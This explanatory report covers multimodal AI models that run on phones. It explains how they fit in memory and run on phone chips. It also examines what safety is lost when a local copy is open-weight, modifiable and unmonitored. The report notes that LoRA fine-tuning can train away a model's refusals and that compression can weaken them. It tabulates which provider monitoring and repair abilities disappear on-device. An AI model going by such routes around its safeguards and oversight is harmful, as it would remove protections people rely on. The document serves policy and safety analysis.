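# Multimodal AI models that run on phones, and the safety of local copies that can be modified and are not monitored

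## What local, open-weight, modifiable and unmonitored each mean

A local AI model runs on the user's own device, such as a phone, rather than on a company's servers. Google and Apple build such models into their recent phones to summarize messages, transcribe speech and read text in photographs. People can also download other models, including Google's Gemma 4 family, and run them on a phone inside an ordinary app. A local model works without an internet connection, adds no server fee per request and can keep private material on the device. The company behind the model also no longer sees what people ask of it. If the company has published the model as well, anyone can alter their copy, including the behavior it learned in training to prevent harm.

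"Local", "open" and "unmonitored" are separate properties. A phone sold in 2026 can hold one model that has only some of them and another that has all three.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A company trains a model, and a user downloads it, as a file of weights. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and even a model small enough for a phone has billions of them. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. The device turns the request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next fragment of text. It adds that fragment to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

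A multimodal model takes in more than text and has additional weights for the other kinds of input. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has an encoder of 150 million weights that converts images into a form the language model can use, and another of 305 million for sound. Anyone who has the weights and a program that can read them can run the model without contact with the developer.

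Someone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each typically a request paired with the desired answer. A less computationally demanding variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights frozen and trains only small matrices inserted throughout the network, which together form an adapter. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the guide to a toolkit Apple has since retired, calls for 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task, 5,000 or more for a complex one, and a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory. The finished adapter took up about 160 MB. The same procedure works whatever the examples teach, so a developer can use it to give a model a house style and someone else can use it to train away the model's refusals.

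### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can put safeguards in a model's weights, mainly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. They also remove some harmful material from the training data. Separate software, called a filter, can check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A provider can also oversee accounts by recording who asked for what, reviewing those records automatically or by hand, and suspending customers.

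*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes how Google protected its own phone model at the time. Google trained the model with safety in mind, added safety examples to the data for its adapters where that applied, and ran both the prompt and the result through filters before an app received anything. It deliberately left out oversight of accounts. The Android service that runs the model keeps no record of a request or its answer after processing them.

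Each kind of safeguard depends on who runs the model and who can change it. Refusal training lasts only as long as nobody changes the weights. A filter works only if the program that runs the model calls it, so whoever writes the program decides whether to use the filter. Oversight requires a provider that can see the requests. People who run downloaded weights on their own phones control both the weights and the program, and no provider sees what they ask.

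### The four properties

A model is local when it runs on the user's own device. Whether it is local depends on the request more than on the app, because the same feature can run in different places on different phones. In their conference talk *Gemini Nano on device*, Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) explained that Google offers developers a hybrid option, which uses the phone's own model where there is one and a cloud model elsewhere. When an audience member asked whether a phone assistant's answer about the weather came from the phone or from a server, Muntenescu could say only that she expected a server. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a similar mixture, in which one programming interface gives apps access to both Apple's on-device model and cloud models such as Claude and Gemini.

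A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights. A model can be on a phone without being open-weight. Recent Pixel phones store the weights of Google's Gemini Nano, but Google does not publish them, and its *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers from extracting them.

A copy is modifiable when the person who runs it can change its weights and use the changed version. Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can do this, but a customer who only sends requests to someone else's copy cannot. A closed model can still be partly modifiable. Until 2026, for example, Apple let developers attach their own adapters to a model whose weights it had never released to the general public.

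A model is unmonitored when no provider reviews the content of requests and answers, whether automatically or through staff, in one conversation or across many. A filter that blocks an answer on the phone and reports to nobody is therefore not monitoring. Usage metrics are a borderline case. Apps reach Gemini Nano through Google's ML Kit toolkit. According to the toolkit's *Terms & Privacy*, inputs and outputs stay on the device, but Google receives metrics on performance and use, partly to "detect misuse or abuse". Such metrics might show that an app makes an unusual number of calls, but not what the calls were about.

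A conventional cloud chatbot is closed and its provider reviews conversations, so it has none of the four properties. The five cases below each have between one and four of them. The first two are models that Apple and Google manage as part of the phone's operating system. The third and fourth are the open Gemma 4 E2B weights, first in a phone app and then on a server that the user rents. The fifth is Private Cloud Compute, the server system that Apple's devices use for requests too demanding to run locally.

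| Case | Local | Open-weight | Modifiable | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device system model | Yes | No | No, since the 2026 systems | Yes, by Apple's account |
| Gemini Nano 4 as an Android system service | Yes | No | Not through the current interface | Yes for content; Google receives usage metrics |
| Gemma 4 E2B inside an app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the app itself sends requests to someone |
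| Gemma 4 E2B on a rented server | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the host |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No | No | No | Yes, by Apple's account |

### Two routes onto a phone

Models reach phones in two ways. The company behind the phone's operating system can install and update a system model, which serves requests from apps across the device. Or an app's developer can choose a model, deliver it with the app or as a later download, and run it on the phone. Muntenescu and Gaymond explained that Android apps use ML Kit to access the system model, Gemini Nano, while developers can run language models of their choice with Google's LiteRT-LM software. In iOS 27, apps call Apple's model through the Foundation Models framework, and developers use Core AI to run models they supply.

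The main reason for apps to share a model is to save storage. Gaymond said the models that Google ships take up roughly 3 to 4 GB in total, which would use a lot of storage if a hundred apps each carried a copy. A central service can also queue requests and attribute battery use to the app that caused it. However, Google supports the shared model only on fairly recent and expensive phones. Developers who want to support more phones can include a model in their own app, but then they have to test it on each kind of device themselves.

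Gemini Nano 4 shows how narrow that support can be at first. Samsung's folding phones were the first to carry it, as Android Authority (2026) reported in July, and Google's Pixel 11 series followed in August, according to *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026). Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* still lists only those seven phones under version 4, though older versions of Nano run on many more. The open model has no such list. Google's developer guide *Gemma 4* gives speed measurements for E2B on Samsung's S26 Ultra and Apple's iPhone 17 Pro, neither of which has Gemini Nano 4.

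### Gemini Nano 4 and Gemma 4

Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4 are the best test of these definitions because they are very similar models that differ greatly in who controls them. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026), Google's announcement of the model, describes it as the base for Gemini Nano 4. Gemma 4 comes to Android in two sizes, E2B for speed and E4B for harder tasks, and Google told developers that code they wrote for it would work unchanged on phones with Nano 4. *Build intelligent Android apps* (Chang, 2026) describes Nano 4 as built on Gemma 4's architecture and further optimized for battery life and performance. The two models are therefore closely related but are not the same file, and the extra optimization suggests that some of their weights differ.

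AICore, an Android system service, distributes and updates Gemini Nano 4, runs it on the phone's AI hardware and applies safety filters. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore has no direct access to the internet, so new models are downloaded through a separate open-source component. AICore can exchange data with only a short list of other system packages, and Google can change that list only through a full operating system update. AICore processes each request in isolation and keeps no record of it, but the app that made the request can still keep its own record, according to the write-up of Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk.

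Within these limits, an app can largely choose what to ask the model. Chang's demonstration app, a travel planner, sends Nano 4 a photograph of a restaurant bill and specifies that the reply should consist of a title, an amount and a category from a fixed list. Developers can choose the fast or full version of the model, manage the conversation history, and declare tools, which are functions in the app that the model may call. However, AICore gives each app a quota, blocks apps that exceed a longer-term battery allowance, and refuses requests from apps that are not in the foreground.

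In an older version of its documentation, Google told developers that they could supply a LoRA block (a set of adapter weights) to tune Gemini Nano for their app. The current version omits that sentence but carries no notice that the option has ended. Google (2025) described training adapters for particular features, such as summarization, so that quality would hold up across different versions of Nano. The terms of service prohibit outside developers from extracting the weights or bypassing the safety features. Someone with deep control over a phone might still get further than the terms allow, though encrypting the weights can make that harder.

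Gemma 4 E2B has no comparable barrier. Google published the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive license, and users can download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Google's guide also explains how to convert fine-tuned weights into the format LiteRT-LM reads and run the altered model. The standard version in that format is a 2.58 GB file. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google has prepared a version of E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel phones, so apps can run the open model on the phone's specialized hardware too.

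The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes filtering the training data and further training to align the models with Google's safety policies. Google tested the models without safety filters and found few violations of those policies in any size, for text or images. This is a sensible way to test models that will be used without Google's filters, but the results apply only to the weights as Google released them, not to a copy that someone has since retrained. The developer of each app decides whether to add filters. The Gemma Team also commits to monitoring how people use the models downstream. For copies running offline on private phones, that can hardly involve more than following what people publish or report, since the requests never reach Google.

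Keeping Gemini Nano 4 closed does little to keep its capabilities from someone who wants an altered model, because that person can start from Gemma 4 instead. It does protect the model that most apps on the phone will call by default. An app developer who relies on Nano gets Google's weights and filters and cannot quietly weaken either for the app's users, while a developer who ships Gemma has to decide which weights and filters to use.

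### What apps may change on Apple's systems

Apple's current on-device models are AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, a natively multimodal model with 20 billion weights that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple reserves the larger model for its most capable chips. In October 2026, Julien Simon, a writer on AI, studied Core Advanced on a Mac laptop using only the system's built-in monitoring tools. He found in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026) that an app never accesses the model directly. The app calls Apple's framework, and a system service then passes the request to separate processes, one for the model and one for the small guard models that screen the input. His laptop measurements are indirect evidence about the iPhone, but Apple's interface for apps is the same on both.

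Apps can write the prompt, add images and let the model call tools such as a barcode reader. They also have some control over the filters. In a forum thread titled *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, one developer described using a more permissive setting that Apple provides for transforming existing text. The developer complained that requests which had worked a few weeks before began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. This is a single report, and a change by Apple may not have caused the failures. Still, Apple can change how a local model behaves on millions of phones by sending out an update, which no publisher of open weights can do to copies that people have already downloaded.

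Until 2026, members of Apple's developer program who accepted the terms could download a toolkit containing the assets of Apple's system model, run the base model on their own computers, and train and test an adapter there. They needed special permission from Apple to distribute the adapter in an app. The model was not open-weight, but developers could change its behavior with an adapter, which left Apple's base weights unchanged. Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the model.

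Apple has now ended this. The last release of the toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems. When a developer asked about a successor in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Another reply, in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, directed developers to Core AI for additional customization. Simon observed that Apple still uses adapters for its own features, and said he assumed that outsiders' adapters would have broken at every update. That fits the retraining burden described in Apple's guide, and the decision can be explained without a safety motive.

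The change could improve safety or weaken it. Developers can no longer use an official adapter to change the behavior of Apple's model. But a developer who needs altered weights has to bring a different model through Core AI, and an open one will often be the obvious choice. The safeguards are then the ones that came with that model, except any the developer has removed.

### Models on other people's machines

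The same E2B weights can run on a rented server. Shrivastava notes in *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* that developers can fine-tune Gemma 4 on their own hardware or on cloud platforms. A model moved to the cloud is no longer local, but it remains open-weight and modifiable because the customer chooses which weights to load and what software surrounds them. Whether it is unmonitored depends on the host, which may inspect very little of what its customers compute. Even a host that inspects nothing has a customer account, a payment record and the power to switch the machine off, whereas no company is in that position when the model runs on an offline phone.

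Private Cloud Compute is the reverse case, since it is remote but, if Apple's account is right, unmonitored. Apple writes in its description of its models that the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the requirements behind this claim. The servers must retain nothing after a request, no administrator may have privileged access to a machine while it runs, attackers must be unable to single out a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to check the software. Apple publishes that software for inspection, and its devices trust only versions it has cryptographically approved.

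These are Apple's own statements, but others can test them, which makes them more trustworthy than an ordinary privacy policy. The protections in Google's data centers deserve more caution. Apple extended the system there in 2026 and said at the announcement that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

An unmonitored model can still be filtered. In a post on Apple's forum under the heading *Foundation Models*, a developer reported that a filter blocked some answers from the Private Cloud Compute model, and that this model lacked the permissive setting available for the on-device model. Apple can also restrict use without reading anyone's requests, because its terms for these features provide for usage limits and enforcement. Users have no copy of the model to modify, since the weights stay on servers that Apple controls.

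### The combination at issue

The safety concern is about models that are local, open-weight, modifiable and unmonitored at once. Of the five, Gemma 4 E2B inside a phone app is the clearest example. If one of these properties is missing, some obstacle remains. If the model runs on a rented machine, the host can end the service. If the weights are not public, anyone who wants to modify the model must first extract or steal them. If users cannot alter their copy, it keeps its refusal training. If a provider reviews requests, it may notice misuse and act on it. When all four properties hold, the person with the phone decides which safeguards stay in place, and no provider can find out what that person decided.

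## How a phone runs a multimodal model

A phone can run a multimodal model if the weights fit in its memory and its chip can process them quickly without overheating. Gemma 4 E2B, with 5 billion weights, is small enough. In 2026 developers also ran models with 20 to 35 billion weights on phones, either by compressing the weights drastically or by leaving most of them in the phone's storage until the model needed them.

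### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone photographs a train timetable and asks Gemma 4 E2B, running inside an app, when the last train leaves. The phone encodes the image, then processes the prompt, then generates the answer.

Image encoding turns the photograph into tokens, the units a language model works with. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token represents a small square of the picture. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Gemma's encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each three-by-three block of patches into one token, so a token covers 48 by 48 pixels. The software limits each image to a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting, and resizes the photograph to fit.

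With a limit of 280 tokens, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has to shrink from 12 million pixels to at most 280 × 48 × 48, or 645,120. The software multiplies each side by the square root of the ratio of the new pixel count to the old, about 0.23, and rounds down to a multiple of 48. The resulting image of 912 by 672 pixels becomes 266 tokens. The small print on the timetable may become illegible.

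Other models convert images to tokens differently. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured six small vision-language models, which take in images and text, on three devices and ten benchmarks. SmolVLM2-500M turns every square image into 1,088 tokens, however small. Qwen3.5-2B produces more tokens for larger images, from 64 at 224 pixels wide to 1,024 at 1,008 pixels wide. Two of the six models have no separate encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model.

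The image tokens and the question's tokens together form the prompt. In the next stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, layer by layer. An operation called attention relates the tokens to one another, and the phone saves some of the results in a key-value cache (KV cache) so it doesn't have to compute them again. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. The phone then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, in a stage called decoding. For each new token, it reads the model's weights again, reads the cache and adds an entry to it.

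### Which parts of the chip do the work

A phone's chip contains several processors that share main memory. The CPU handles general computing, the GPU specializes in graphics and other highly parallel work, and the NPU specializes in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists speeds of roughly 0.5 trillion operations per second for the CPU, 4 trillion for a recent GPU and more than 15 trillion for a recent NPU, though these figures are for different numerical precisions. Inside Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, one unit multiplies matrices, a vector unit does most of the other arithmetic, and a small core schedules both.

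The NPU helps most with image encoding and prefill. In those stages, the phone processes hundreds or thousands of patches or tokens together and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decoding, the phone fetches the same weights to produce a single token, so it spends most of its time moving data, which the NPU does no faster than the CPU or GPU. On phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, Cai and colleagues measured a memory bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB per second for the CPU and GPU but only 39.7 GB per second for the NPU.

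A model on a phone reads a prompt much faster than it writes a response. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong and Jiang, 2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights read 1,473 prompt tokens per second on a phone's NPU and wrote 17.9 tokens per second, so reading was about 82 times as fast.

Dong and Jiang used this to speed up agents that operate a phone's apps for the user. Such an agent normally writes out its reasoning and then an action. Their system, DroidPrefill, puts a lettered list of possible actions in the prompt and checks which letter the model rates most likely at the end of prefill. If one letter is clearly the most likely, the agent carries out that action without further decoding. This reduced the time per step by up to 85%.

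NPUs are also less flexible than the other processors. Developers commonly prepare a model for a fixed maximum prompt length before installing it. Dong and Jiang found that only 1.8% of one conventional agent's requests fit within 4,000 tokens. Preparing the model for 16,000 tokens let it handle more of the requests but slowed down even short ones.

An NPU's speed in practice depends heavily on the software. Cai and colleagues found that Qualcomm's GENIE and the open-source llama.cpp both decoded about 23 tokens per second. In prefill, however, GENIE processed 1,464 tokens per second and llama.cpp processed 115, because llama.cpp did its matrix multiplications on the vector unit and left the matrix unit unused. In Dong and Jiang's later tests, llama.cpp reached 898 tokens per second in prefill. They used a different model, but the result suggests that most of the gap came from the software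 and that llama.cpp's developers have since narrowed it.

Studies differ on which processor decodes fastest. Cai and colleagues found that the CPU was usually fastest, at up to 70 tokens per second, with the GPU close behind and the NPU last. Yang and colleagues found that no processor was consistently fastest. On the OnePlus 13T, a Snapdragon phone, with 4,096 tokens of context, SmolVLM2-500M generated 60.5 tokens per second on the CPU and 39.9 on the NPU, while Gemma 4 E2B generated 10.4 on the CPU and 24.3 on the NPU.

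Attention accounted for most of the difference. Gemma's attention uses wide matrices that keep the NPU's matrix unit busy, while the software that Yang and colleagues used sent models with narrower matrices to the vector unit. None of the five text models that Cai and colleagues studied has attention as wide as Gemma's, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also ran different programs on the CPU and the NPU, so their figures reflect differences in software as well as hardware.

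Phone makers have reasons to decode on the NPU even when another processor is faster. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnerInfer* that NPUs use much less energy than GPUs, and that running a model on the GPU can interfere with drawing the screen. Most commercial systems for running models on phones therefore rely on the NPU.

### Estimating memory and speed

Two formulas give a first estimate of whether a model suits a phone. The memory that the weights occupy is

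bytes of memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

In July 2026, the startup PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, a multimodal model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the original model's 27 billion weights need 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB, several times the memory of any current phone. PrismML's smallest version uses 1.125 bits per weight, which gives about 3.8 GB. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists the size as 3.9 GB.

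The other formula concerns decoding. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the phone must read all of them from memory each time. When the model is answering a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At an illustrative bandwidth of 75 GB per second, Bonsai could generate at most 75 ÷ 3.9, or about 19, tokens per second. At the 57 to 60 GB per second that Cai and colleagues measured on Snapdragon phones, the limit would be about 15. Even if the uncompressed model fit on a phone, it could generate at most 1.4 tokens per second at 75 GB per second, so compression makes a model faster as well as smaller.

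PrismML's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* reports a measured speed of about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which means the phone reads roughly 43 GB of weights per second. Real speeds fall short of the limit because the phone must also read the cache, do the arithmetic and coordinate its processors.

Speculative decoding partly gets around the limit. A much smaller model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. Google supplies a drafting model of 76 million weights with E2B. PrismML also has a drafting model for Bonsai, which made decoding 1.37 times as fast on Nvidia hardware, according to PrismML's *Bonsai 27B gguf*.

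An iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves only about 6 GB for a model, according to PrismML, and the weights, the cache and other working data all have to fit in that space. Interfaze's *Bonsai 27B Gguf*, a copy of PrismML's model card, lists peak memory use for the language model alone as 5.2 GB with about 4,000 tokens of context and 5.6 GB with 10,000. If memory use keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 6 GB at around 16,000 tokens, although the model nominally supports 262,000. PrismML also offers the option of storing the cache at 4 bits, which allows a longer context. Requests that include a picture need some extra memory because the phone then loads the image encoder too.

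### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 different values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. To reduce the resulting error, the software usually multiplies each group of weights by a shared scale factor, which is stored more precisely. In the smallest Bonsai, every weight is either −1 or +1, which takes one bit. Each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight.

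PrismML's larger version also allows weights of zero. Storing one of three values takes at least 1.58 bits, and the scale factor brings the total to 1.71 bits per weight, for a published size of 5.9 GB. Existing software packs the weights less tightly. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model that fits on* reported that the actual packages are about 7.2 or 8.5 GB, depending on the program. PrismML intends this version for laptops.

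Compression on this scale weakens a model's abilities, and image understanding more than most. PrismML compared both versions with the original on 15 benchmarks, two of which test vision: MMMU Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, and OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures.

| Ability | Original (54 GB) | Laptop version (5.9 GB) | Phone version (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
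| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The phone version lost 13 points in vision and less than 4 in mathematics. PrismML stores the image encoder at 4 bits rather than 1, so much of the vision loss probably comes from the language model that interprets the encoder's output. The phone version also lost 14 points in tool use, so the company's claim that tool use stays within a few points of the original is at best true of the laptop version. PrismML's method still does better than conventional compression, which produced a 9.4 GB version of the same model with an overall score of 72.7. PrismML's chief executive confirmed Apple is among the companies testing the technology, though he called the talks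 very early.

These scores also depend on a thinking mode, in which the model writes its reasoning before it answers. At 11 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take a minute and a half. PrismML's video of Bonsai answering questions about images on an iPhone gives little idea of the wait, because the company had processed the images in advance. Compression can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which the benchmarks don't measure.

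Google prepares its small models for compression with quantization-aware training, which simulates low precision during training so that the weights can adjust to it. The mobile versions of Gemma 4 mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights. For text alone, this reduces the memory needed for E2B's weights from 4.6 to 0.8 GB and for E4B's from 9.0 to 2.3 GB.

These models are larger than their names suggest. E2B has 5 billion weights, of which Google counts 2.3 billion as "effective", and E4B has 8 billion, of which it counts 4.5 billion. Most of the rest are in lookup tables, and the phone needs only a few entries from these for each token. Google's memory figures match the effective weights, so they appear to leave out the tables. This helps explain why the E2B download is about three times as large as its memory figure.

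### What Gemma 4 can see

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists image benchmark scores for the models in thinking mode, at two limits on the number of image tokens. The 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 serves as a comparison, though it is far too large for a phone in this form.

| Benchmark | E2B, 280 tokens | E2B, 1,120 tokens | E4B, 280 tokens | E4B, 1,120 tokens | 31B, 1,120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
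| MMMU Pro (college-level questions) | 43.2 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 76.9 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with figures) | 53.0 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 85.6 |
| MedXpertQA MM (medical questions) | 22.5 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 61.3 |
| InfographicVQA (reading infographics) | 44.6 | 63.9 | 54.8 | 70.0 | 92.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (document errors, lower is better) | 0.496 | 0.290 | 0.307 | 0.181 | 0.131 |

Extra image tokens barely affect scores on college-level, mathematical and medical questions, but they help a great deal with reading. With 1,120 tokens instead of 280, E2B scores 19 points higher on infographics and makes about 40% fewer errors on documents. An app that answers questions about timetables should therefore use the higher limit, even though the phone then has to process about four times as many image tokens.

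A model can sometimes process a more detailed image with almost no extra computation. InternVL3.5-1B, another model in the study by Yang and colleagues, cuts images into tiles and produces 1,280 tokens whether a square image is 672 or 784 pixels wide. On a benchmark of everyday scenes, it answered 30.7% of questions correctly at the smaller size and 32.5% at the larger.

E4B still performs far worse than the 31B model, especially on medical questions, but small models have improved quickly. E4B matches or beats Gemma 3 27B, Google's previous open model with 27 billion weights, on nearly every image benchmark for which the report gives both scores, though E4B used thinking mode and the older model did not.

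### Leaving most of the model in storage

Phones have far more flash storage, which holds apps and photos, than working memory, but flash is much slower. Storing a dense model's weights in flash helps little because the phone needs every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model is better suited to flash because its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token.

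*DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a system that runs a model of about 750 billion weights on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory by keeping most of the experts on the internal drive. The model's total size determines how much storage it needs, while the time per token depends on how many experts each token uses and how often the same ones recur. The main difficulty is that the system cannot identify which experts to fetch until the router has run, and it cannot do their part of the computation until they are in memory.

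AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's on-device models, keeps all 20 billion weights in flash. When a prompt comes in, a small block of the model selects a set of experts, and the device loads them into memory alongside a large group of shared experts that every request uses. Together they make up an ordinary dense model with 1 to 4 billion weights. Because flash is too slow to swap experts for every token, the device uses the same set for many tokens before selecting a new one.

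If each weight took 4 bits, the whole model would occupy 10 GB of storage, but the active part would need only 0.5 to 2 GB of memory. Apple sets the active size for each use. Dictation and speech use 1 billion weights. In comparisons with the old dictation, people preferred the new version 44.7% of the time and the old one 17.6%. The drawback of Apple's design is that the experts have to suit a whole stretch of text rather than each token.

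MiniCPM-V 4.7, an open-weight multimodal model of October 2026, goes back to selecting experts for each token and is designed to load them before they are needed. The Chinese company ModelBest developed it with the OpenBMB open-source community. The larger of its two versions has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. The China Science Daily article *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启* (张, 2026) explains that neighboring layers of the model receive very similar inputs, so the software can predict which experts the next layer will need and start loading them while the phone computes the current layer.

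The router still makes the final selection, so a wrong prediction slows the model down but doesn't change its answer, and developers don't have to retrain the model. In ModelBest's tests, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time in most settings. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the model generated over 13 tokens per second using 3 GB of memory, according to IT之家's *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型 MiniCPM-V 4.7，仅 3GB 内存可实现 13+ token/s 解码速度*. It is slightly faster than the phone version of Bonsai and uses less memory, but it needs far more storage.

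A device that guesses which experts to load sometimes reads data it does not use, but the extra reading seems modest. In a controlled comparison on the MacBook Air, *DeepInfer-Mac* found that this speculative loading increased the amount of expert data read by 5.4% and raised decoding speed by 21%.

The method is improving quickly. On December 4, 2026, ModelBest released MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a 15-billion-weight model for agents. IT之家's *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B，在 AA-Index 中位列 20B 以下模型第一* (2026) reported that it ran at 52 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with no memory limit and at 30 with about 3 GB. Confining the model to a small part of the phone's memory thus slowed it by about 40%.

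Unlike Apple's model, Bonsai and MiniCPM-V 4.7 are open-weight. ModelBest published a fine-tuning method with MiniCPM-V 4.7 to help developers add abilities without losing existing ones. Someone who wants to alter a local model can therefore choose one larger than the few billion weights that would fit in a phone's memory at ordinary precision.

### Delay and heat

Memory capacity was no longer the main obstacle for the small models that Yang and colleagues tested. All three of their devices had 16 GB: the OnePlus 13T and two development boards, one with a Qualcomm chip and one with a Rockchip chip. With 4-bit weights, the models occupied between 0.2 and 2.5 GiB on the Qualcomm devices. The cache could take up as much memory as the weights. At 16,000 tokens, it occupied 0.1 GiB for Gemma 4 E2B but 2.5 GiB for NEO1.5-2B, a model of similar size with a form of attention that uses more memory.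 Memory capacity remains a major constraint for Bonsai, which only just fits on an iPhone.

Speed was a problem even for small models. In one test, Qwen3.5-2B had to navigate a phone's Wi-Fi settings in five steps, looking at one to three full-size screenshots at each. On the OnePlus, it took up to 37.4 seconds per step and 146.4 seconds in all. In another test, it summarized a video from 512 small frames. It took almost 98 seconds to produce the first word and two minutes to complete the summary.

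A question about one photograph is a much lighter task. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 729 tokens per second when processing input across the three NPUs, so it could process 1,024 image tokens in about 1.4 seconds once the encoder had produced them. CoreAI Model Zoo's *MiniCPM V 4.6 CoreAI*, a community version of a model with 1.3 billion weights, runs on the GPU of an iPhone 17 Pro and answers questions about photographs at about 51.5 tokens per second.

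Part of the delay comes from a mismatch between the models and the chips. Attention includes a step called softmax, which converts a list of scores into proportions that add up to one and requires an exponential for each score. The vector unit of Qualcomm's NPU has no instruction for exponentials, so it approximates them with multiplications and additions. In one attention operation on 1,024 tokens, softmax took 1.87 of 2.76 milliseconds and matrix multiplication took 0.28. The matrix unit, which gives the NPU its advantage, is idle much of the time. A cloud server can fill such gaps with other people's requests, but a phone usually has one request to work on. Rockchip's NPU looks up exponentials in a table, and softmax still took the largest share of the time there.

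Linear attention saves memory on long prompts by replacing most of the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. About three quarters of Bonsai's attention is linear, according to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. But Yang and colleagues found that linear attention ran on Qualcomm's NPUs at only 0.29 to 0.70 times its speed on the same chip's GPU. The vector unit had to rearrange the data before each matrix multiplication, which left the matrix unit almost idle.

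Heat limits how long a phone can keep working at full speed. During the Wi-Fi task, the OnePlus's NPU reached about 95°C while encoding the first screenshots and later peaked at 107°C. The phone then lowered the NPU's clock speed to protect it, which slowed image encoding and prefill. The outside of the phone reached 69°C in this task and 55°C in the video test. Zou and colleagues say the back of a phone must stay at or below 42°C to be comfortable to hold.

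Slower decoding can reduce power use. In an experiment with text-polishing software, Zou and colleagues found that running the model on the phone took at least 38% more power than sending the request to a server. Phones normally run the NPU and memory at top speed throughout decoding. Lowering their speeds cut their power use by 44%, and the model still wrote more than 10 tokens per second, about twice the average reading speed of 4.8. A person reading the answer as it appears would hardly notice the difference, but an agent that writes long reasoning before each action would take longer to finish. Lower clock speeds during decoding also don't reduce the heat from encoding one screenshot after another.

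## What usage monitoring does, and what is lost without it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and answer, find patterns across many requests or accounts, act against a user, repair or withdraw the model for everyone at once, and learn how often people misuse it. Moving the model to the phone affects these five abilities differently, and the effects also depend on whether the model is an open-weight copy in an app or a system model that the phone's maker updates.

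| What a provider can do on its servers | Open-weight copy on a phone | System model on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Check each request and answer | Partly lost: an app can include a filter, but the user can replace the app | Partly lost: the filter still blocks, but the maker doesn't see what it blocked |
| Find patterns across requests or accounts | Wholly lost | Wholly lost for content; some usage metrics remain |
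| Warn, ban or report a user | Lost, except for warnings an app displays | Mostly lost: the maker can restrict apps, but doesn't know what a person asked |
| Repair or withdraw the model for everyone | Lost for copies people already have | Kept for phones that install updates |
| Learn how often misuse happens | Lost, except for indirect evidence | Mostly lost |

### Checks, bans, repairs and counts

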